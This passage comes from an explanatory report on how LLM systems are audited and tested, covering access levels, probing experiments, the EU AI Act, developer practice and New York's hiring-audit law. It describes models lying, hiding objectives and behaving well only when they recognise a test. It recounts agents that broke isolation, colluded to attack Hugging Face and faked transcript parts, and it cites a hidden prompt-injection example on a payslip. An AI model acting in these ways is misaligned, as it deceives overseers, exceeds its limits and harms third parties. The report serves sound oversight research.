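3. They also chose how many queries the probe could use and how large it was, which stood for the auditor's computing power.
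4. They trained the probe with only those resources and tested it on cases it had not seen.
5. They repeated this 64 times for every combination, with different random seeds.

In the first task, the probe had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a lender's classifier approves 70% of one group and 62% of another, the gap is 8 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

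This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. With 100 queries split equally between the groups, the 95% interval for the lender's 8-point gap is about ±18.5 points by the usual formula. With 10,000 queries, it is about ±1.9 points.

In the second task, the auditor asked a classifier about one case, and a dishonest company sometimes reported the classifier's output for a different case. To make the swap hard to detect, the researchers chose a similar case that the classifier had put in the opposite category with about the same confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers.

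A probe that saw only the final decisions had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.50, no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. On average, adding the classifier's raw score raised this by 0.08, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per classifier. A company can easily report "refuse" instead of "approve", but it is harder to invent internal activity that fits the auditor's question.

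The third task was to detect lies by four LLMs with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model had standing instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it would not otherwise have given. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the standing instructions. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve.

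| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts with one layer were therefore slightly better than 3,000 without any. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The benefit also depended on the model. With only the text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 and 0.21.

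The probes did much worse on kinds of lie not seen in training, such as a model denying that it knew something after the user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, it fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. More data or more layers sometimes made this worse, probably because the probe learned details specific to the original lies. Auditors rarely have labelled examples of the lies that matter most, so the lower figures may be a better guide to how well the probes would work in practice.

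Only the experiment on lies provides direct evidence about LLMs, because the fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. In that experiment, the auditor without internal access was weak because it received only a compressed count of the words in the question and the reply, so it couldn't look up whether the statement was true. A person who looked up the facts could probably catch most of these lies without internal access. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do better with the same resources.

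The main finding, that the value of access depends on the question, still seems likely to hold. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender approves one group more often should ask to run more queries before asking for the weights, but more queries may reveal nothing about whether someone is falsifying the answers.

### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a real investigation, an auditing game in which teams had to discover an objective hidden in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

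This supports Casper and colleagues' view, but a single team's failure could be due to bad luck or less skill. We can't tell from the result whether the weights or the training data mattered more, since the successful team had both. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in which probes with white-box access were only slightly better at detecting deception than black-box methods.

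### When a model recognises a test

Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is reasonable for a loan classifier but less safe for an LLM, which may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). For example, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the ordinary evaluations that Williams and colleagues showed it.

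Suppose a model behaves badly in 1 of every 100 real conversations, but recognises 99% of test questions and never behaves badly on those. If the lender asks 3,000 test questions, the model will mistake only about 30 of them for real use. The probability that it behaves well on all 30 is 0.99^30, or 74%, so the lender would probably see no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate.

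Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, though recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), also by Apollo Research, gives three reasons why outsiders should not test only the final version of a model shortly before its release. The first is evaluation awareness. The second is that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The third is that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

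Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Access to a model's internals can reveal awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in its replies, as it did in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, now often discuss this evaluation awareness. Some describe suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test and checking whether the model then behaves worse. An auditor who has only the replies can't run that experiment or detect awareness that doesn't appear in them.

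### Levels of assurance

If an audit's reliability depends on access, its readers need to know what access the auditor had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies with the most capable models.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with token probabilities and chains of thought, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
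| 2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

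In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

The levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about what they examined. An auditor might test a company's best-known model while a less restricted version runs inside the company. Or the company might relax a filter or connect a new tool after the test. At level 2, auditors would check that the model they test is the one customers use, which a lender renting a model usually has to take on trust.

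Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit if companies bought more of them. That is a reason to look carefully at the recommendations, but the levels are useful even to someone who thinks most companies need only the lowest. A level 1 auditor can truthfully report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can help with new kinds of cyberattack. If the report doesn't state the level, a reader could easily conclude that the model can't.

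### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI invited two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

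- The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits.
- They could investigate seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.
- OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
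- They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It also limited direct quotation from the chains of thought to 30 snippets.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis. It reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

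Most of this was outside-the-box access. The investigators lacked even the minimum access to the main model that Cen and Alur recommend, yet they found out things they could hardly have learned from queries, such as how hundreds of agents divided up the work. Records of a past event are usually better evidence than new replies. But without the model, the investigators couldn't rerun an agent under changed conditions to test why it had joined in.

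The amount of data also mattered. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 selected transcripts and thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a much larger set. Even the larger set was not fully reliable, because agents had faked small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

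### Why companies limit access

Companies mainly want to protect trade secrets and private data. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used queries to work out features of a model, extract its training data or train another model to imitate it. Weights are more sensitive because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

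People who work inside a company could also carry what they learn to its competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about outside evaluators doing this, according to people familiar with the negotiations. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, despite having publicly supported editorial independence. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

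Casper and colleagues think companies can manage these risks. Auditors could work in secure rooms on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run their analyses through software that never releases the weights. They could also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may take more information with them than an auditor would. This is a fair response to fears of leaks, but it doesn't address a company's wish to avoid embarrassing findings.

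AI companies began giving selected outsiders more access in late 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)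 reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI did agree that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will have some idea of how far to trust a favourable report.

A supplier is unlikely to let an ordinary customer such as the lender work in its offices. The lender could instead choose a model with downloadable weights, which would give it white-box access to the model, though usually not to the training data. It would then need to hire people who know how to work with the weights.

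## How software developers test products built on language models

Companies that build products on an LLM usually don't change the model itself. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in use or on trial. They found that 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights. Of the 20 teams, 17 used models whose weights are secret.

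The product's developers know more than the model's supplier about how the product is used, but they have few ways to change the model's behaviour. If the lender's loan classifier did badly on self-employed applicants, its analysts could retrain it on more of those applicants' records. If a rented LLM writes bad letters to those applicants, the developers can only change the rest of the product, for example by rewriting the prompt, supplying different documents or adding a program that checks the output. They can also switch to another model, but this may break prompts and tests tuned to the old one. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running for this reason.

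The developers also have to create most of their own tests. In the same study, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 75% of teams used no formal benchmark, partly because few benchmarks suited their products and new ones were hard to build. (Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.)

### Duties under the EU AI Act

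The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides legal duties in a similar way. The supplier of a general-purpose model must document it and tell businesses that build on it what the model can and can't do. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the supplier must also evaluate it, including with tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. A business that builds a system on the model and puts it into service under its own name is the "provider" of that system. A business that uses the system in its work is a "deployer".

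A lender in the EU that built its own assistant would be both its provider and its deployer. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess whether people are creditworthy. If the assistant recommended refusing loans, the lender would have to test it before use, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. As a deployer, it would also have to assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the lender bought a finished assistant from a software company, that company would normally be the provider. An assistant that only explained interest rates would probably not count as high-risk.

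The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending. A lender should check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

Even if a supplier met all its duties, the lender's assistant could still quote last year's interest rates, because the lender chose the documents. To meet the duty to set thresholds in advance, developers must also be able to say what a good result is, which many find hard.

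### What practitioners do

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held between February and May 2025 with 19 people who develop LLM products. Only four were software engineers. The rest were researchers, designers, data scientists and marketing professionals, working on products such as a legal research tool and software that summarises clinical conversations. The interviews revealed ten practices.

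| Practice | Example | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks, or informal trials judged by feel | Trying many prompts to provoke errors | 12 |
| User feedback | Thumbs up or down | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Lawyers checking legal accuracy | 15 |
| Automated tests | Word-overlap scores, LLM judges | 13 |
| Turning broad aims into criteria | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" | 14 |
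| Choosing metrics | Picking one number that managers can follow | 14 |
| Making improvised tests reusable | An internal testing platform | 11 |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | A workshop for designers and engineers | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | A library of prompts | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | Presenting a case to management | 10 |

Most of these practices depend on human judgement. Only three participants used LLM judges, and none ran a standard suite of benchmarks on their product, though some consulted public rankings when choosing a model.

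User feedback was the most common practice, but several participants doubted the value of simple ratings. A thumbs down on a legal answer doesn't show whether the model cited the wrong case or misread the right one. Users and developers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. A participant who worked on voice controls for cars described a test in which the model did something only loosely related to the request. The engineers called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

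One team reported F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, because colleagues found it easier to follow than two numbers. The formula is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The loan classifier has a precision of 62.5% and a recall of 50%, so its F1 is about 56%. F1 alone doesn't show that the classifier misses half the defaults.

### The results-actionability gap

The participants also described five challenges. One was agreeing with colleagues on what the evaluation was for, which ten participants found difficult. At one company, product managers, designers and engineers turned out to be discussing different things. They settled on groundedness, which is whether the documents given to the model support its answer, because it was the measure people rejected least.

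Thirteen participants struggled to define what they wanted to measure. A rule against offensive words, for example, doesn't work for a music catalogue that includes songs and artists with offensive names. Thirteen had difficulty choosing a method, and some teams launched products without evaluating them. Ten faced practical obstacles, such as unreliable connections to the model or being unable to afford experts.

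The most common challenge, reported by 17 of the 19, was turning results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. It arises partly because valid feedback doesn't always suggest a remedy. One team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team took this seriously but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

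Even a precise score may not show which part of the product is at fault. One participant asked her colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would make them withdraw the product. Another participant described teams that learned of a problem late in development, launched anyway and never fixed it.

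The figure of 17 refers to people who described the difficulty in an interview, not to teams that never improved anything. The researchers recruited them partly through their own networks. Tracing a fault through connected components was also hard before LLMs, as van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge. But an LLM product adds components that interact in ways that are hard to predict, and developers usually can't inspect the most important one, the LLM itself.

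### Finding the cause of a score of 0.5

Suppose the lender's assistant answers questions about loans. For each question, a search program called a retriever selects a few passages from the lender's documents. The software adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer. The lender tests the assistant on 200 questions, and an LLM judge checks whether the passages support everything in each answer. The judge marks 100 answers as fully supported, so the groundedness score is 0.5.

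The developers could look for the cause like this:

1. They check the judge. A loan officer rereads all 200 answers and finds that the judge wrongly failed 20 that had only reworded a passage. The real score is 0.6, with 80 failures.
2. They check the retriever. In 30 of the 80 failures, the passages contained the information needed and the model departed from it. In the other 50, the right passage was missing and the model made something up.
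3. They do the retriever's job by hand. For those 50 questions, they put the right passage into the prompt and run the model again. It now gives a supported answer to 40 of them, so a perfect retriever could raise the score from 0.6 to about 0.8.
4. They vary the prompt and the model. With the right passages in place, 40 failures remain. The developers try a stricter prompt, a different model, and both together.

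The first three steps need a record of what the retriever found and what the model received. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends storing this as a trace, a log of every step between the request and the answer. Its case studies suggest that traces speed up the search for a cause, but the studies are qualitative and did not measure how much time developers saved. At two minutes per answer, the loan officer's rereading would take almost seven hours. Someone who knows the lender's documents would then have to find the 50 missing passages.

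The score also doesn't count some of the retriever's mistakes. If the retriever picks last year's rates and the model copies them, the answer is fully grounded but wrong. The lender would also have to check the 120 supported answers for accuracy.

For problems like the fourth step, van der Maden and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time, measuring the effect, and then keeping or reversing the change. Suppose the developers' experiments would repair the following numbers of the 40 remaining failures:

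| | Current prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0 | 10 |
| New model | 0 | 30 |

Developers who try the stricter prompt first gain 10 answers and keep it, then gain another 20 from the new model. Those who try the new model first see no benefit and go back to the old one, then gain 10 answers from the stricter prompt and may stop there. Testing one change at a time still helps developers see which change had which effect, but it can miss improvements that need two changes at once.

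One participant described faults that came from a combination of six things, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Six components with three settings each have 3^6, or 729, combinations, while changing one component at a time from the current version takes only 13 tests, including the current version. A sensible compromise is to change one component at a time and also test changes to pairs that seem likely to interact, such as the prompt and the model.

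The developers also have to distinguish real effects from luck. Suppose a new prompt fixes 14 of the 200 answers but ruins 6 good ones, so the score rises by 4 percentage points. If the prompt made no real difference, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time. The developers need more questions or repeated runs before they can be confident that the prompt helped.

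### Evidence from Microsoft and from students

Most of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees had no dedicated staff or software for evaluation, so their difficulties might simply reflect a lack of resources. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied Microsoft, which has far more evaluation staff and software. They interviewed 26 people from its product teams, then surveyed its developers and received 332 responses, of which 182 covered LLMs.

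In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual testing effort and 36.3% said their teams lacked proper ways to evaluate their products. (*Results-Actionability Gap* misquotes the first figure as the share of effort spent on manual testing and the second as the share of teams that do have proper mechanisms.) Just over half said that complex prompts involved too many variables to test with confidence. These figures suggest that money doesn't remove the problem. However, fewer than 3% of the 12,878 people contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

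Some of the trouble came from habits developers had learned on ordinary software. One interviewee described many arguments about what counted as a bug. A member of one product team said engineers also tended to expect every test in a benchmark to pass, as they would with unit tests, whereas 63 failures might just show the limits of the system.

Nahar and colleagues also asked about solutions. About 57% of respondents had worked with experts to define their own metrics, 50.6% had used LLM judges, and 43.3% had replaced tests for one exact answer with tests that accept a range. Very few had tried these methods and found them unhelpful. The share was highest for LLM judges, at 3.3% of all respondents. These figures show that the methods are popular, but the researchers didn't measure whether the products improved.

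Beginners tested in much the same way. Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, analysed 99 individual reports by undergraduates who had built 21 applications with an LLM at their core. The students had learned several software testing methods and were graded partly on their testing. Even so, the most common approach was exploratory testing by hand, with goals set beforehand. Unplanned manual testing came second, and fewer students described automated tests.

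Some of the faults were ordinary programming errors, such as code that parsed the model's reply incorrectly. Others came from the model, which named ingredients that weren't in a photograph or recommended the same outfit whatever the user asked. One student noted that bugs in the model's responses were sometimes hard for a teammate to reproduce. Another reported changing a prompt many times until the results were consistent and correct. A prompt revised this way is fitted to the inputs it was tested on, so it may work less well on others.

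The students' reports can't show how professionals work, and Magalhaes and colleagues don't say how many students used each method. But the similarities suggest that manual testing isn't just a habit of people trained before LLMs existed.

### What open-source projects test

The code of open-source projects gives more direct evidence than interviews and reports, which depend on what people remember and choose to mention. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 agent projects that were public on GitHub in May 2026. Of these, 87.3% had conventional software tests, and 49.7% had some way to evaluate the agent's behaviour, such as a benchmark or a simulated attack. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests with hostile inputs. Such a test might give the lender's agent a payslip containing the hidden instruction "approve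 this loan".

These counts show that a project contains a test, not that the test works or that anyone runs it, and they give little indication of how much testing each project does. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined individual unit tests in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*. They collected about 127,000 from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications, then classified random samples of 377 and 382 tests by hand.

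More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts, such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went into the part where the model decides what to do, and prompts appeared in around 1% of the tests. That 1% is only about four tests, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is clearly small. A developer who rewrites a prompt in one of these projects usually has no automated test to show whether anything got worse.

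The study may miss some tests of prompts, because it counted only functions with standard names in Python files. A team that evaluates its prompts in a spreadsheet or on a separate platform would appear in the study not to test them. This could help explain why Dai and colleagues found ways to evaluate behaviour in half of the projects they examined. The two results are also compatible because a project with one evaluation script and 1,000 ordinary tests would count fully in Dai and colleagues' study and hardly at all in the study that counted functions.

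Even the predictable code has gaps in its testing. An agent's harness is the software around the model that carries out its decisions. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (October 2026), Xiong, Ge and colleagues examined the harnesses of ten popular agents, focusing on the code that depends on the model's output. In the lender's product, this would include the code that reads a monthly repayment from the model's reply and copies it into a letter.

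On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code. The researchers also planted small faults in it, for instance by changing a "greater than" to a "less than", and counted how often a test failed as a result. The tests caught 34% of the faults on average, and the rate ranged from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code.

Developers can test this code without running a model. They can write a stand-in that always returns the same reply, such as "$412.50", "about 400 dollars" or an empty message, and check that the software handles each one properly. A product shouldn't crash when the model leaves out a number, even if a good letter is hard to define. The range between agents also suggests that much better testing is possible. However, realistic stand-ins take work to build because they have to match the data and state the rest of the harness expects.

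### Are vibe checks a stopgap?

Researchers disagree about why developers rely so much on informal trials. According to Van der Maden and colleagues, an earlier study of people who build text-generation systems treated reliance on manual inspection as a phase that would last until better metrics arrived. They also read Nahar and colleagues as treating manual testing as a burden. They themselves see vibe checks as a necessary response to LLMs, and think researchers should help developers do them more systematically instead of trying to replace them.

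Developers' best argument for judging outputs informally is that someone has to notice a quality before anyone can measure it. One study participant, who worked on police software, began by trying prompts by hand to learn what to look for. He then generated a larger set of responses with different prompts, models and settings, and gave them to users to rate. Another participant, who was developing a writing assistant, read characters' lines aloud and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet. She called this "vibes", although it was fairly systematic. The argument also fits the finding that people's criteria change as they read outputs, so a developer who fixed every metric before reading any outputs would probably measure some of the wrong things.

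The interviews can't show that informal judgement is necessary for its other purposes, though. Developers might rely on it because they lack time, training or suitable tools, which would produce the same pattern in every study. The researchers acknowledge that their background inclines them to emphasise social factors and to see some challenges as permanent.

Vibe checks are also a poor way to estimate how often something goes wrong. If one refusal letter in 50 gives a false reason, a developer who reads 20 letters has a 67% chance of seeing no false reasons. A developer comparing an old prompt with a new one may also favour the one they have just written. The lender could remove that bias by mixing the letters and hiding which prompt produced them, as the study of physicians did with medical answers.

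So the two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Reading outputs informally seems necessary for discovering what can go wrong, and better metrics are unlikely to replace it for a new product. To decide whether a fault is common enough to delay a launch, developers need to count how often it occurs, even if the count relies on one loan officer's judgements.

### Remedies

Developers can make test results easier to act on by deciding what a failure would mean before they run the test. One of the practitioners interviewed used system-theoretic process analysis, a method for analysing hazards. His team listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements, and linked every test to a requirement. The lender, for example, might want to prevent an applicant from receiving a false reason for refusal. It would then require every reason in a letter to match the decision record,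 and write a test that compares the two. If the test fails, the developers know which requirement the product has broken, though they may still have to find out whether the prompt or the model caused the failure. The evidence for this method is one practitioner's favourable account.

Another remedy is to turn every failure into a test. When a loan officer finds a letter with a false reason, the developers store the applicant's file (without her name), the prompt and a description of what the letter should have done. They rerun the whole collection after every change. Hasan and colleagues urge developers to adopt such regression tests for prompts, which could also catch changes in behaviour after a supplier updates its model.

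Grading is again the main expense. Running 500 collected cases five times each would cost the lender $25 at one cent a run, but a loan officer spending two minutes on each letter would need about 83 hours to read them all. Programs, or LLM judges whose accuracy has been checked, would have to do most of the grading.

A collection of past failures is also a poor sample of normal use. If the assistant passes 95% of these cases, its success rate with real applicants could be higher, because the cases are unusually hard, or lower, because the developers have already adjusted the prompt to handle them. To estimate that rate, the lender needs a separate random sample of recent letters.

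Developers can have difficulty collecting examples of failures when they aren't allowed to read users' conversations, as is common at Microsoft. One team there planned to measure how much people changed the generated text before using it. The lender could similarly compare each draft with the letter the loan officer sent. Large edits would suggest a bad draft, although a hurried officer might send a bad draft unchanged.

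The evidence for these collections is encouraging but limited. One of the teams in *Results-Actionability Gap* said that keeping records of its evaluations had saved weeks of work. In the Microsoft survey, 29.6% of respondents had used scheduled automated evaluations, and almost all of them found these useful. Neither study compared products developed with and without the practice.

Tools that help people write criteria, such as EvalGen, have had a little more direct testing, but the EvalGen study had only nine participants and did not measure whether their products improved. One of van der Maden's interviewees used an LLM in a similar way, giving it a list of qualities he had learned to look for. He made the final decision himself, and he found the LLM's scores less useful than its specific examples of what was weak in an output. Unlike an example, a score of 4 out of 10 may not show a developer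 what to change.

The remedy with the best measurements tests the code around the model, called the harness. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses an LLM to write tests for code that depends on model output. It first identifies the data and conditions each part of the harness expects, so that the tests use realistic stand-ins. Its tests detected 43 of 250 known bugs from the projects' histories, while the best existing tool detected 2. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, including 88 that were previously unknown. The agents' developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

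HarnessTester still missed 207 of the 250 known bugs, and its designers ran the comparison themselves. But a confirmed bug gives a developer a place in the code to change, which most of the 19 practitioners couldn't get from their evaluations.

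## How auditors and other specialists evaluate outputs without machine-learning training

Unlike developers, many of the people who have to judge LLM outputs can't change the product when they find a fault, and most of them have no training in machine learning. The lender's compliance officer has to decide whether its refusal letters are lawful. An assurance auditor, whose job is to check what a company claims about itself, may have to sign a report on the assistant. Clinicians review medical answers, lawyers check citations, and civil-society groups test chatbots on behalf of the people they serve. Ordinary users judge answers every day, usually with nobody to ask for help.

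Auditors and other specialists know their own fields, even though they are not experts on the model. A lawyer, for example, knows better than an engineer whether a letter breaks the law. Evaluation is much easier when someone has already turned the question into a calculation, as New York City did in a law on hiring.

### An audit that needs only division

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers screen people for jobs or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

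DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor works out the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, which is the share of applicants in that category whom the tool selects. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

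Suppose a conventional screening tool has processed 1,850 applicants from three groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| B | 800 | 240 | 30% | 0.75 |
| C | 50 | 18 | 36% | 0.90 |

US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so group B's result would worry an employer, even though the city's law sets no minimum ratio. Group C's ratio looks better, but the group is too small to support a firm conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 1.31, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 for group B.

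The ratio doesn't show why the tool selects fewer people from group B, or whether it picks good employees. But two auditors with the same records will get the same figure, and neither has to know how the tool works. The city's rules therefore require auditors to be independent of the employer and the tool's maker, but don't require a qualification in machine learning.

Even when the arithmetic is easy, employers may not do it, and nobody may check whether they have. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit calling New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

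### A recruiter's chatbot has no selection rate

A recruiter using a general chatbot might paste in a CV and ask for a summary, some interview questions or a polite rejection letter. The chatbot doesn't select candidates in any of these tasks, so the auditor has no selection rates to calculate.

It is unclear whether the law applies to a chatbot that summarises CVs. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a covered tool must use machine learning or a similar technique, play a part in an employment decision or screening, and substantially assist or replace human judgement. The chatbot clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the last is debatable. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers and employment agencies must arrange the audit, but an employer may not know which of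 its recruiters use a chatbot, or for what.

An auditor could create a selection rate artificially. Suppose she submits 1,000 CVs to the chatbot twice, once with typical men's names and once with typical women's names, and asks whether to interview each person. It recommends 60% of the men and 57% of the women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.95. When she asks it to recommend only outstanding candidates, it picks 20% of the men and 14% of the women, a ratio of 0.70. Both ratios are correct, but whether either describes the chatbot in actual use depends on what recruiters type, and many will type neither question.

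A summary can also disadvantage someone without recommending anything, such as by calling a man "confident" and a woman "abrasive" on the same evidence. To count such cases, the auditor has to decide which words matter and read many summaries. The auditor could instead use the employer's hiring records, which do contain a selection rate. But that rate reflects the recruiter and the chatbot together, and it doesn't show whether the recruiter ignored the chatbot.

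### Governance, model and application audits

The New York audit is a compliance audit, in which an auditor checks something against a fixed requirement. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance about LLMs, because standards are still immature and one model has so many uses. They also propose risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong, and divide auditing into three layers.

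| Layer | What the auditor checks | What the auditor must know | Access needed | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The supplier's management, records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what | Corporate governance, and how to deal with people | Staff, premises, documents and training data | Mainly the supplier's managers, with extracts for regulators and product developers |
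| Model | Performance, robustness, information security, truthfulness and training data, before anyone builds a product on the model | How to evaluate machine-learning models | The model and its training data | The supplier and product developers |
| Application | Whether the product is lawful and fits the model's intended uses, and how it affects people before and after launch | The field in which people use the product | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | The public, at least in summary |

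For an LLM-based recruitment assistant, the governance auditor would check that the model's supplier has documented which uses it intends and forbids. The model auditor would measure, among other things, how well the model performs on unusual inputs. The application auditor would check that recruitment is a permitted use, run tests such as the paired-name test, and confirm that someone keeps monitoring the results. The scheme deals with discrimination mostly in the application audit, since what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country.

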